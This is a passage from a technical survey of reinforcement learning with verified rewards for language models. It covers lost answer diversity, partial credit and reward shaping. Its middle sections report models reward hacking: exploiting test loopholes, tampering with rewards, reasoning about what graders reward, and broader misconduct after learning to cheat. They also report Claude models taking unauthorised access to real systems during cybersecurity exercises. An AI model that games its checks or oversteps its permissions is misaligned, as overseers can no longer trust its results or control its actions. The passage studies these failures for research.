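Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the third. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token. At $\beta = 0.1$, 000 alone has 97%. The other six correct sequences have about half of the probability in the conditioned base model, but almost none after training.

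He argues that the policy's limited memory does not force this outcome, because other settings of the same policy come much closer to the conditioned base model. However, the setting that best covers the correct sequences succeeds only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model. In this toy problem, preserving variety means giving up nearly all the accuracy that training was supposed to add. Large language models can represent far more than the toy policy can, and nobody knows how severe the trade-off is for them.

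When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, the policy could represent the ideal distribution exactly, but it still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty. Starting from a solution found with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse considerably. This suggests weakening the penalty gradually, although his tests covered only the toy problem and he calls his general conclusion a qualitative prediction.

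### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

Researchers measure the loss of variety by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Dymetman cites three studies (Yue et al., Li et al. and Kruszewski et al.) in which training on verified rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large $k$, sometimes below the base model's.

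Concentration harms neither measure on a prompt the policy always solves, but the harm appears on other problems. Suppose the three answers above use three different methods, the policy carries its mix of methods over to a new problem, and only the third method works there. The base model uses that method 1% of the time, so the probability that at least one of 256 samples uses it is 92%. The probability is 99.8% for the conditioned base model. It is 54% for the policy produced by gradient ascent, which uses the third method 0.3% of the time, even though its accuracy on the original prompt rose from 41% to 99%.

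One remedy is to train the policy to approximate the base model conditioned on answering correctly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues) defines this target by removing incorrect answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \cdot)$, is infinite if the policy might write a wrong answer, because the target gives every wrong answer zero probability. The reverse order, $\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, \pi)$ with $p_*$ as the target, is usable and penalises the policy for neglecting correct answers. Minimising it amounts to imitating the base model's own correct answers, which is a problem on prompts where the base model produces almost none.

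Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences between these two extremes. According to Dymetman, a co-author, settings closer to the second gave more diverse answers, with some loss of precision.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Some correct answers should not be reinforced. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with a binary reward for the final answer. Four annotators then looked for correct answers with faulty reasoning and sorted them into six kinds. Some faults do not affect the final answer, such as finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $|x|$. In other cases an invalid method gives the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the working breaks down and the correct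 result then appears without a derivation.

To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other kinds of unsound answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely cause, but the evidence is correlational, and the annotators had found only 21 miracle steps.

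A reward for the final answer reinforces recall as much as derivation. If the most likely answer in the earlier example is a recalled result with made-up working, gradient ascent raises that answer's share of all successes from 73% to 96%.

Larger models also produced unsound answers. On 32 questions where the small model's correct answers had all been unsound, the rate of unsound answers was 4 of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. These are 2025 models on questions chosen to provoke the fault, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

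This problem also makes the evidence on coverage harder to interpret. With enough samples, a model may reach the right number by luck or recall, and pass@k counts that as a success. On the 2024 AIME, the small model solved 26.7% of problems with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts, while its ordinary pass@k was about 31 points higher. Some of the coverage that base models seem to lose in training may therefore have come from luck or recall rather than sound reasoning.

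Mang and colleagues replaced the binary reward with a score from 0 to 10, given by a trained model that checks the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and the share of problems solved soundly in 1,024 attempts rose to 62.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the scores for training the grader and judged the final results, which favours the method if Gemini consistently misses certain errors. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's judgements and found no bias towards the new method. Still, 17.6% of the solutions to which the grader gave full marks were unsound.

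### Passing the check without doing the task

Programs that pass their tests by cheating are another kind of undeserved success. A binary reward distinguishes cheating from honest attempts only by how often each passes, and on hard tasks cheating passes more often.

Suppose a policy attempts a task honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. In the other 1%, it uses an exploit that always passes. The average reward is 0.208. Before any division by the standard deviation, each exploit has an advantage of +0.79, while the average honest attempt has an advantage of −0.008. Successful honest attempts are still reinforced, but honest attempts as a whole become slightly less likely. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time instead, the exploit's advantage falls to +0.05. An unpatched loophole therefore does the most harm on tasks far beyond the policy's ability.

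Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy finds it by chance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether models find and learn exploits without being told to. It used four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

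Skill at exploiting can also carry over to new loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 kinds they had not seen. When told to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Testing whether a model can find loopholes therefore does not show whether it will use them.

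### Effects on other behaviour

Learning to cheat on tests might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic had earlier studied, in a controlled setting, how satisfying the letter of a task but not its spirit could develop into more serious misconduct. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking in coding environments also misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces broader bad behaviour.

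*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partly reproduces the effect with open tools. It uses programming-contest problems in an environment deliberately left open to several exploits. In one version the prompt describes the exploits, and in the other the model first trains on documents about them. Because both versions inform the model about the exploits, they are better evidence about what follows from reward hacking than about how often models discover it unaided.

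One possible link between cheating on a test and wider misbehaviour is that the model learns to seek reward from the grader. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward, and reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A reward-seeking model and a model that simply does the task earn the same binary reward when the grader checks exactly what the designers intended, but they behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

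A 2026 assessment by Anthropic shows how hard it is to trace serious misbehaviour back to training. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret piece of information, a goal with a clear test of success. Anthropic found that the models were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task and tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet. This behaviour would be consistent with training on rewards that ignore how a model succeeds, but Anthropic could not identify a definitive root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the rewards directly encouraging it. Anthropic also states that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it is fixing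 or removing environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

### How hard are verified rewards to exploit?

Binary verified rewards are hard to exploit in two respects. A policy cannot collect partial credit without finishing the task, and a fixed program does not overrate strange outputs in the way a learned reward model can. But "verified" covers checks of very different strength. Yang and colleagues include rules that test only the format of a response, comparisons with a known answer, and unit tests for code. A comparison of a final number with the known answer can be exploited in few ways other than guessing and recall. Unit tests can be exploited in more ways, since the program under test may be able to detect or alter them.

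The kind of error matters more than the error rate. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $g$ of right ones, purely at random. The average reward on a prompt with success probability $p$ is then

$$f + (1 - f - g)\,p$$

and its gradient is the correct one multiplied by $1 - f - g$. With $f = 0.05$ and $g = 0.1$, the policy still moves in the right direction, with 85% of the original signal. A systematic error is more dangerous. If a verifier wrongly accepts only one answer in a thousand, but those answers share a feature that the policy can reproduce, training can make them common. An error rate measured before training therefore gives no upper limit on the rate afterwards.

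A binary reward can worsen the effect of a faulty check. Suppose one of ten unit tests expects a wrong output. A correct program fails that test, so a reward that requires passing all ten goes only to programs that special-case it. Take a group with one special-cased program that passes all ten tests, a correct program that passes nine, and two poor programs that pass three each. Under the binary reward, the correct program has an advantage of −0.58, the same as the poor ones. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, its advantage is +0.84. The special-cased program still has the highest advantage, at +1.15, but training no longer discourages the correct one.

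## Partial credit when success is rare

Suppose four programs pass 6, 3, 3 and 0 of ten tests. A binary reward for passing all ten gives each program 0, so GRPO has no learning signal. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The best program gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the middle two get 0. The update then favors the best program over the worst, even though neither passed every test.

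If all four programs had passed three tests, partial credit would have added nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this condition in terms of variance. Write the reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the binary outcome, $\Phi$ measures progress and $\beta$ is its weight. Within a group,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

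When every rollout fails, $O$ is constant and the only reward variance left is $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ (GRPO's normalisation then cancels $\beta$). This term is positive only if rollouts in the same group reach different intermediate values, so the task must have such values and the policy must attain more than one of them. Li and Shi call this condition reachability. Potential-based shaping, a form of partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged, does not guarantee reachability.

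### Binary and graded rewards on video puzzles

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 5-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In a maze, the video shows a path being drawn from start to goal. In FlowFree, it shows pairs of coloured dots being joined by paths that must not overlap and must fill the grid. In Sokoban, it shows a figure pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then with GRPO in groups of 16.

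The graded reward for FlowFree is a weighted sum of four scores. They measure whether the original dots stay in place (weight 0.35), whether each colour forms a connected region (0.30), how much of the grid the paths fill (0.20) and whether the paths join the right dots (0.15). The maze reward multiplies a score for connecting start and goal by a score for respecting the walls, so a path that cuts through walls gets little reward.

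| Puzzle | Success before reinforcement learning | After 1,000 steps with a binary reward | After training with a graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | no figure reported | 6.1% |

The binary reward did as well as the graded one on mazes, which the model already solved two-thirds of the time. On FlowFree, success stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout training with the binary reward. The graded reward roughly tripled it, though the model still failed more than 90% of the puzzles. Zhu and colleagues report a learning curve only for the binary reward, so their results do not show which reward led to faster learning on mazes.

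The flat FlowFree curve is a little surprising. If the model had a 2.4% chance of solving each puzzle, 68% of groups of 16 would contain only failures, and the other third would still give a training signal. But the grids ranged from 5×5 to 8×8, so the successes probably came mostly from the easiest puzzles, in which case far more groups would have contained only successes or only failures.

### When the policy makes no partial progress

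Li and Shi found a case where partial credit gave no more information than a binary reward. They examined 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The obvious graded reward is the share of failing tests that a fix repairs. Two-thirds of the tasks had only one failing test, so on those the graded reward was identical to the binary one. On the others, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts and did not repair a single test, so every attempt scored zero on both rewards.

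Partial credit helped a 4-billion-parameter model with chains of file operations, where success required completing every stage. The model earned credit for required steps, such as testing a change, and was penalized for breaking rules, such as overwriting a file it had not read. In one controlled comparison, the final success rate was 34% with this reward and 1% when only the outcome was rewarded.

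A separate experiment with three seeds shows how partial credit helps. On four-stage chains, which the untrained model completed about 8% of the time, partial credit cut the share of updates with no learning signal from 65% to 8%. Dynamic sampling cut it only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many episodes. The outcome-only policy caught up by the end of training in this experiment, so partial credit saved time but didn't raise the final success rate.

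The same was true of theorem proving, where a proof checker counts the goals still to be proved and each reduction earns credit. Over five seeds, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 iterations with partial credit and 7.0 without it. The second average excludes one run that broke down. Both versions eventually reached 100%. An earlier single run had suggested a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the effect reversed when Li and Shi repeated the run. They disclose that an AI coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, so independent replication would be valuable.

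No reward can reinforce a step the policy never tries. In another of their tasks, an agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported a successful write but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when the prompt explained the rule, so it never earned the credit for reading it. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes. After one demonstration of the right sequence, the agent succeeded on all the held-out tasks.

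Differences between rollouts are also not enough if they have little to do with success. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs far beyond its ability and gave it credit for running tests and editing files. The number of productive actions per attempt rose from about 1.5 to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the training directly rewarded those actions. The model still fixed essentially no bugs.

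### Screening a reward before training

A designer can test reachability before spending anything on training:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for each of several prompts from the untrained policy.
2. Score the same rollouts with every reward under consideration.
3. Count the groups in which each reward takes more than one value.

The sample has to be large enough to detect rare partial progress. If a policy made partial progress in just under 2% of attempts, a sample of 156 attempts would still contain none about 5% of the time. Yet at that rate, about one in seven groups of eight attempts would contain some partial progress, which could be enough to start learning.

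*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screen at the investment company Vanguard. The model rewrites a user's question as a search query, and a fixed search system then looks for documents that contain the answer. The researchers generated eight rewrites per question with the untrained model and scored the results with several rewards.

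The binary reward, which checks whether the answer appears near the top of the results, gave the rewrites different scores in only 6.5% of groups. A graded retrieval reward, which also measures how high the answers rank and how faithful the query is to the question, did so in 41.4%. The final reward adds a rubric, applied by a second language model, with weighted criteria based on expert judgements of about 100 rewrites. Adding the rubric raised the share to about 44%.

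| Method | Groups with different rewards | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Binary reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Retrieval reward plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Adding the rubric hardly changed the share of usable groups, but only rewards that included it did better than leaving the question unchanged. Screening rewards by their share of usable groups can therefore rule out those that give no signal, but it cannot show whether a signal leads towards the goal.

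The gap between the graded and binary results may exist partly because the software replaced uniform groups with new ones only when training on the graded rewards. The comparison between the two graded rewards does not have this problem, although each figure comes from a single run.

All the figures in the table are measured, but the paper's figure of 43% for hard-prompt groups that give no signal is calculated from a success rate of 10% and groups of eight. When Bansal and colleagues counted the groups in which every rewrite scored zero, they found 18%. If that count and the screen describe similar groups, about three-quarters of all groups were unanimous successes. The graded rewards would then have helped mainly by separating good rewrites from better ones, which addresses saturation more than rare success.

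Bansal and colleagues expect the method to work in law and medicine, but they did not test it in those fields or in finance, their motivating example. Their experiments used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the retrieval reward relies on those answers.

### Reward variance and learning speed

The same principle applies to rewards from a learned reward model. Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that learning can be slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. Learning speed also depends on the reward variance, the variance of rewards across the outputs that the current policy produces for a prompt. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 rank two outputs in the same order as rewards of 1 and 0,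 but have a much lower variance.

Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If the reward variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum learning time is ten times longer. This bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy that the policy trains on. The proof starts from the fact that a language model's gradient shrinks as the reward variance falls. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot grow back quickly. Since the result is only a lower bound on learning time, high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

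They also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from one that is almost entirely inaccurate. This is possible because accuracy counts every pair of outputs equally. Suppose there are 100 possible outputs, and a reward ranks the best one first but the rest in reverse order. Its accuracy is only 2%, yet the policy can quickly learn to produce the best output if the reward scores it far above the rest.

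Reward variance depends on the policy, so a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with higher variance could produce a better model than training on the true reward.

The proofs assume exact gradients and no division by the standard deviation, so they apply less directly to GRPO, which enlarges small differences in reward.

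### More signal without better programs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the reward from the running example, the share of tests passed, in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, using groups of 16. The reward easily met the reachability condition. Of the groups whose rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values.

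With GRPO and the main model, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. At the end of training, single-attempt success rates under the graded and binary rewards differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the binary reward led 46.4% to 44.2%. When each model had 16 attempts per problem, the binary reward led by about 2 points in all four.

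Partial credit also made few new problems solvable. For the main model, Li and colleagues checked which of 3,521 training tasks each version solved in at least one sampled attempt. The two versions had the same outcome on 97% of the tasks. Each solved about 50 that the other did not, and neither solved 774.

They attribute this to the reward itself, because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program that needs a complete redesign may fail only the tests with large inputs, while a program with the right algorithm and one small slip may fail most of the tests, so the graded reward favours the wrong one. Partly correct programs in the same group can also push the model's parameters in conflicting directions and cancel out. Switching from the graded to the binary reward after a third of the training gave 40.6% on a single attempt,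 the same as the binary reward alone.

These results are consistent with those from FlowFree. The main programming model solved about three-quarters of its training tasks by the end, so it had many successes to learn from under either reward, while the FlowFree model had almost none.

A graded reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with a reward that mixed numerical closeness to the answer, the model's confidence, and the length and style of its reasoning. The model scored 28%, compared with 40% under a mostly binary reward and 33% under schedules that moved from one reward to the other. With one seed and 100 test problems, the gap could be due to chance. But a number near the right answer seldom indicates nearly correct reasoning, so there was little reason to expect this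 reward to help.

### Mediocre answers and harmless errors

Partial credit can even delay success. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy with a separate logit for each output. If $V_\pi$ is the policy's current average reward, the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V_\pi\bigr)$$

Suppose the policy writes a correct program with probability 0.01 and a program that passes six tests with probability 0.3, and divides the remaining 0.69 equally among 100 programs that pass none. The average graded reward is 0.19. The correct program's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008, and the mediocre program's at 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123, about 15 times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to one, the mediocre program's faster rise at first makes the correct program less likely.

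With the binary reward, the average reward is 0.01. The correct program's logit rises at 0.0099 and the mediocre program's falls at 0.003, so the correct program becomes more likely from the start. But these are average updates, and a group of eight rollouts would contain the correct program only 8% of the time. The other groups would give GRPO no learning signal.

As the policy concentrates on the mediocre program, the correct one becomes rarer and receives smaller and smaller updates. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre program resembles the correct one, making it more likely can also make the correct one more likely, and the delay may not occur. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the correct program.

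Giving a mediocre output less reward than it deserves can therefore speed up learning. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. They also describe two kinds of error that usually do no harm:

- **The mistaken reward is below the policy's average.** The output still has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. This is less safe under GRPO, which uses the average of the group, so even a small undeserved reward can earn a large positive advantage when the other rollouts get 0.
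- **The policy almost never produces the output.** Its low probability keeps its effect on training small. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so it does not rule out a rare exploit that spreads during a long run.

One adjusted accuracy measure for reward models does not penalise wrong rankings when the outputs people rejected score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

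Shang and colleagues tested the effect of partial credit by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write responses that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the binary reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work.

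With some pairs of constraints that differed in difficulty, however, the model learned both quickly from partial credit, even where the binary reward failed. Screening rollouts can show how often the untrained policy succeeds partly and fully, but a short training run with each reward is a more reliable way to tell which will work.

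## How partial credit is exploited, and shaping that preserves the goal

Partial credit can also train a policy not to finish the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), the agent instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

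Suppose the rider earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap of a circle 10 metres across takes it 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres back, so each lap earns 10 points. If the goal is 50 metres away and reaching it earns 100 points, the direct route earns 150 points. Sixteen laps earn 160, and each further lap adds 10 more.

If the rider also lost a point for each metre it moved away from the goal, riding a full circle would earn nothing overall. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this idea in 1999 into a method called potential-based shaping. The bicycle's failure motivated their result, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026).

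### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. A state is the agent's whole situation, such as the current version of a program that it is editing. When an action takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

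$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes, meaning its middle terms cancel. For example, $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the first step and $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the second. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent's actions cannot change.

A loop of $n$ steps that starts and ends at $s$ earns $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$. This is zero when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is negative, as with minus the distance to the goal, the loop seems to make a profit. But the loop also delays everything that follows. The remaining shaping rewards would have been worth $-\Phi(s)$ and are now worth $-\gamma^n\Phi(s)$, so the total is

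$$(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s) - \gamma^n\Phi(s) = -\Phi(s)$$

This is exactly what the agent would have received without the loop.

By the same argument, the best policy stays the best. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in $s$, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

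The table shows three kinds of extra credit applied to an agent that edits a program until it decides to stop. The potential is the fraction of its ten tests that the program passes, and $\gamma = 1$.

| Tests passing as the agent works | Task reward | Credit for every newly passing test | Credit for the share passing at the end | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, stop | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0 |
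| 0, 5, 10, stop | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0 |
| 0, 6, 0, 6, stop | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |

The agent in the last row breaks its program and then repairs it. Giving credit for every newly passing test rewards this, just as the bicycle's reward encouraged laps. Giving credit for the share of tests that pass at the end removes the incentive to repeat the loop, but still rewards an unfinished program. Potential-based shaping gives the agent credit for progress along the way and takes it back when the agent stops.

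### Conditions for the guarantee

The agent gives back its shaping reward only if the potential is zero when the episode ends. Otherwise it keeps $\Phi(s_T)$, and in the example potential-based shaping becomes ordinary credit for the share of tests passed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. If the designer overlooks this, an agent whose program passes nine tests could gain by working until the step limit instead of submitting.

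A task that never ends has no final state, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ has to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. It does if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the potential doubled at every step and $\gamma$ were 0.5, the term would stay constant.

The shaping rule must also use the same $\gamma$ as the return that the algorithm maximises. If the rule uses 0.99 but the algorithm sums rewards without discounting, each intermediate state lowers the return by $0.01\,\Phi(s)$, so the shaping penalises long rollouts when the potential is positive.

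The original result assumes a potential that stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma's survey describes a later extension to potentials that change over time. The agent receives $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, where each potential is evaluated when the agent arrives in that state, so the middle terms still cancel in the discounted sum.

Müller and Kudenko add that no other kind of extra reward can offer the same guarantee unless the designer knows something about the task's rewards or how its states change. This makes the method attractive when the designer knows little about the task, though other forms of partial credit may also leave the best policy unchanged.

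### Advice about actions

A designer may want to reward a good action rather than a good state, for example running the tests before editing the code. Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to such advice in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

Shaping now changes $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$. The amount subtracted differs between actions, so the action with the highest shaped value may no longer be the best. To recover the original order, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it chooses an action.

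In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to use any advice, by learning a potential from it during training. They claimed that if this potential started at zero, the agent wouldn't need to add back a correction. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The correction at each step is the current potential, $\Phi_t(s,a)$, not the initial one, so it does not stay at zero.

The error appeared in a test on a grid of four squares, where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Under the published method, the agent never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration. With the right correction, it did. However, when the advice was good, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice.

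Their alternative keeps the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, uses it to bias its choice of actions, and gradually reduces the bias to zero. The agent found the shortest path despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers had tuned how fast the bias faded, and a faster fade worked better with the bad advice. A designer who does not know how good the advice is would find it harder to choose this rate.

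### Why the shaping vanishes under GRPO

GRPO usually gives a rollout one advantage, based on its total reward. Let $R_i$ be the task reward of rollout $i$. With $\gamma = 1$ and zero potential at the end, shaping changes the total to

$$R_i' = R_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so they share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. Adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the shaping has no effect.

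When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards therefore remain equal, however much progress some attempts made. Partial credit that changes the advantages in this setting does not meet the conditions of the guarantee, so the designer needs another reason to believe that it preserves the goal. For example, an action-dependent potential leaves $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$ in the total, which varies with the first action.

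Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps, and even that is not always enough. If the algorithm credits each action with all the reward that comes after it, shaping adds a total of $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the credit for the action at step $t$. This total depends on the state before the action but not on the action itself, so it acts as a baseline. It may reduce noise, but it does not change the average update, so it cannot teach a policy that always fails.

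An algorithm with a critic can benefit more from potential-based shaping, because it may estimate an action's value from the immediate reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state. Early in training, when the critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, an edit that raises the share of passing tests from 0.3 to 0.6 gets an advantage of about +0.3, even if the rollout later fails. This bonus disappears as the critic learns to predict the shaped rewards, so shaping acts as a head start. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Wiewiora that, for methods that learn $Q$-values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial $Q$-values and training without shaping.

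Even an ideal shaping potential may not help if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko tested a potential equal to the highest expected reward obtainable from each state, on a 25 by 25 grid. Under this potential the best action always earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent should recognise good moves at once. When its initial value estimates were all −1 or all 1, it still failed to learn the route reliably within 100,000 steps. Estimates of 0 worked much better, and 0.01 worked best. With estimates of 1, the agent has to try every action before it can tell which is best. With estimates of −1, even a poor move can turn out better than expected, so the agent repeats it.

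Shaping rewards may no longer cancel in step-by-step versions of GRPO. The variant in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores before adding them up. This subtracts the average step score from every step, which changes the total by an amount that depends on the number of steps, unless the average is zero. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of current training systems where theory and practice often diverge.

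### Settling for partly correct programs

Most partial credit for language models is not potential-based. The policy keeps this credit at the end of the rollout, so partial credit can change which behaviour has the highest expected reward. Suppose a policy can write a brute-force program that always passes six of ten tests, or attempt a better algorithm that passes all ten with probability $p$ and otherwise none. With a binary reward, the attempt has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, $p$ has to be above 60%, or above 90% if the brute-force program passes nine tests.

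Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, report this kind of behaviour. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters to repair programs over several turns, using GRPO in groups of 16. In preliminary studies, a reward equal to the share of tests passed led the models to keep writing partly correct programs. The researchers replaced it with a staged reward:

| Share of tests passed | Reward |
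|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

In the example above, the safe program now earns 0.2, whether it passes six tests or nine. The attempt earns $p - 0.1(1 - p)$ on average, which is better when $p$ is above 27%. The staged reward still favours the safe program when success is unlikely, but much less than rewarding the share of tests passed does.

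The staged reward also changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose four programs pass 10, 9, 6 and 6 tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the program that passes nine has an advantage of +0.70 and becomes more likely. Under the staged reward, its advantage is −0.58, the same as the two weaker programs. When no program in the group is correct, the stages can still provide a signal. Programs that pass 9, 6, 6 and 3 tests earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and training moves the policy away from the worst one.

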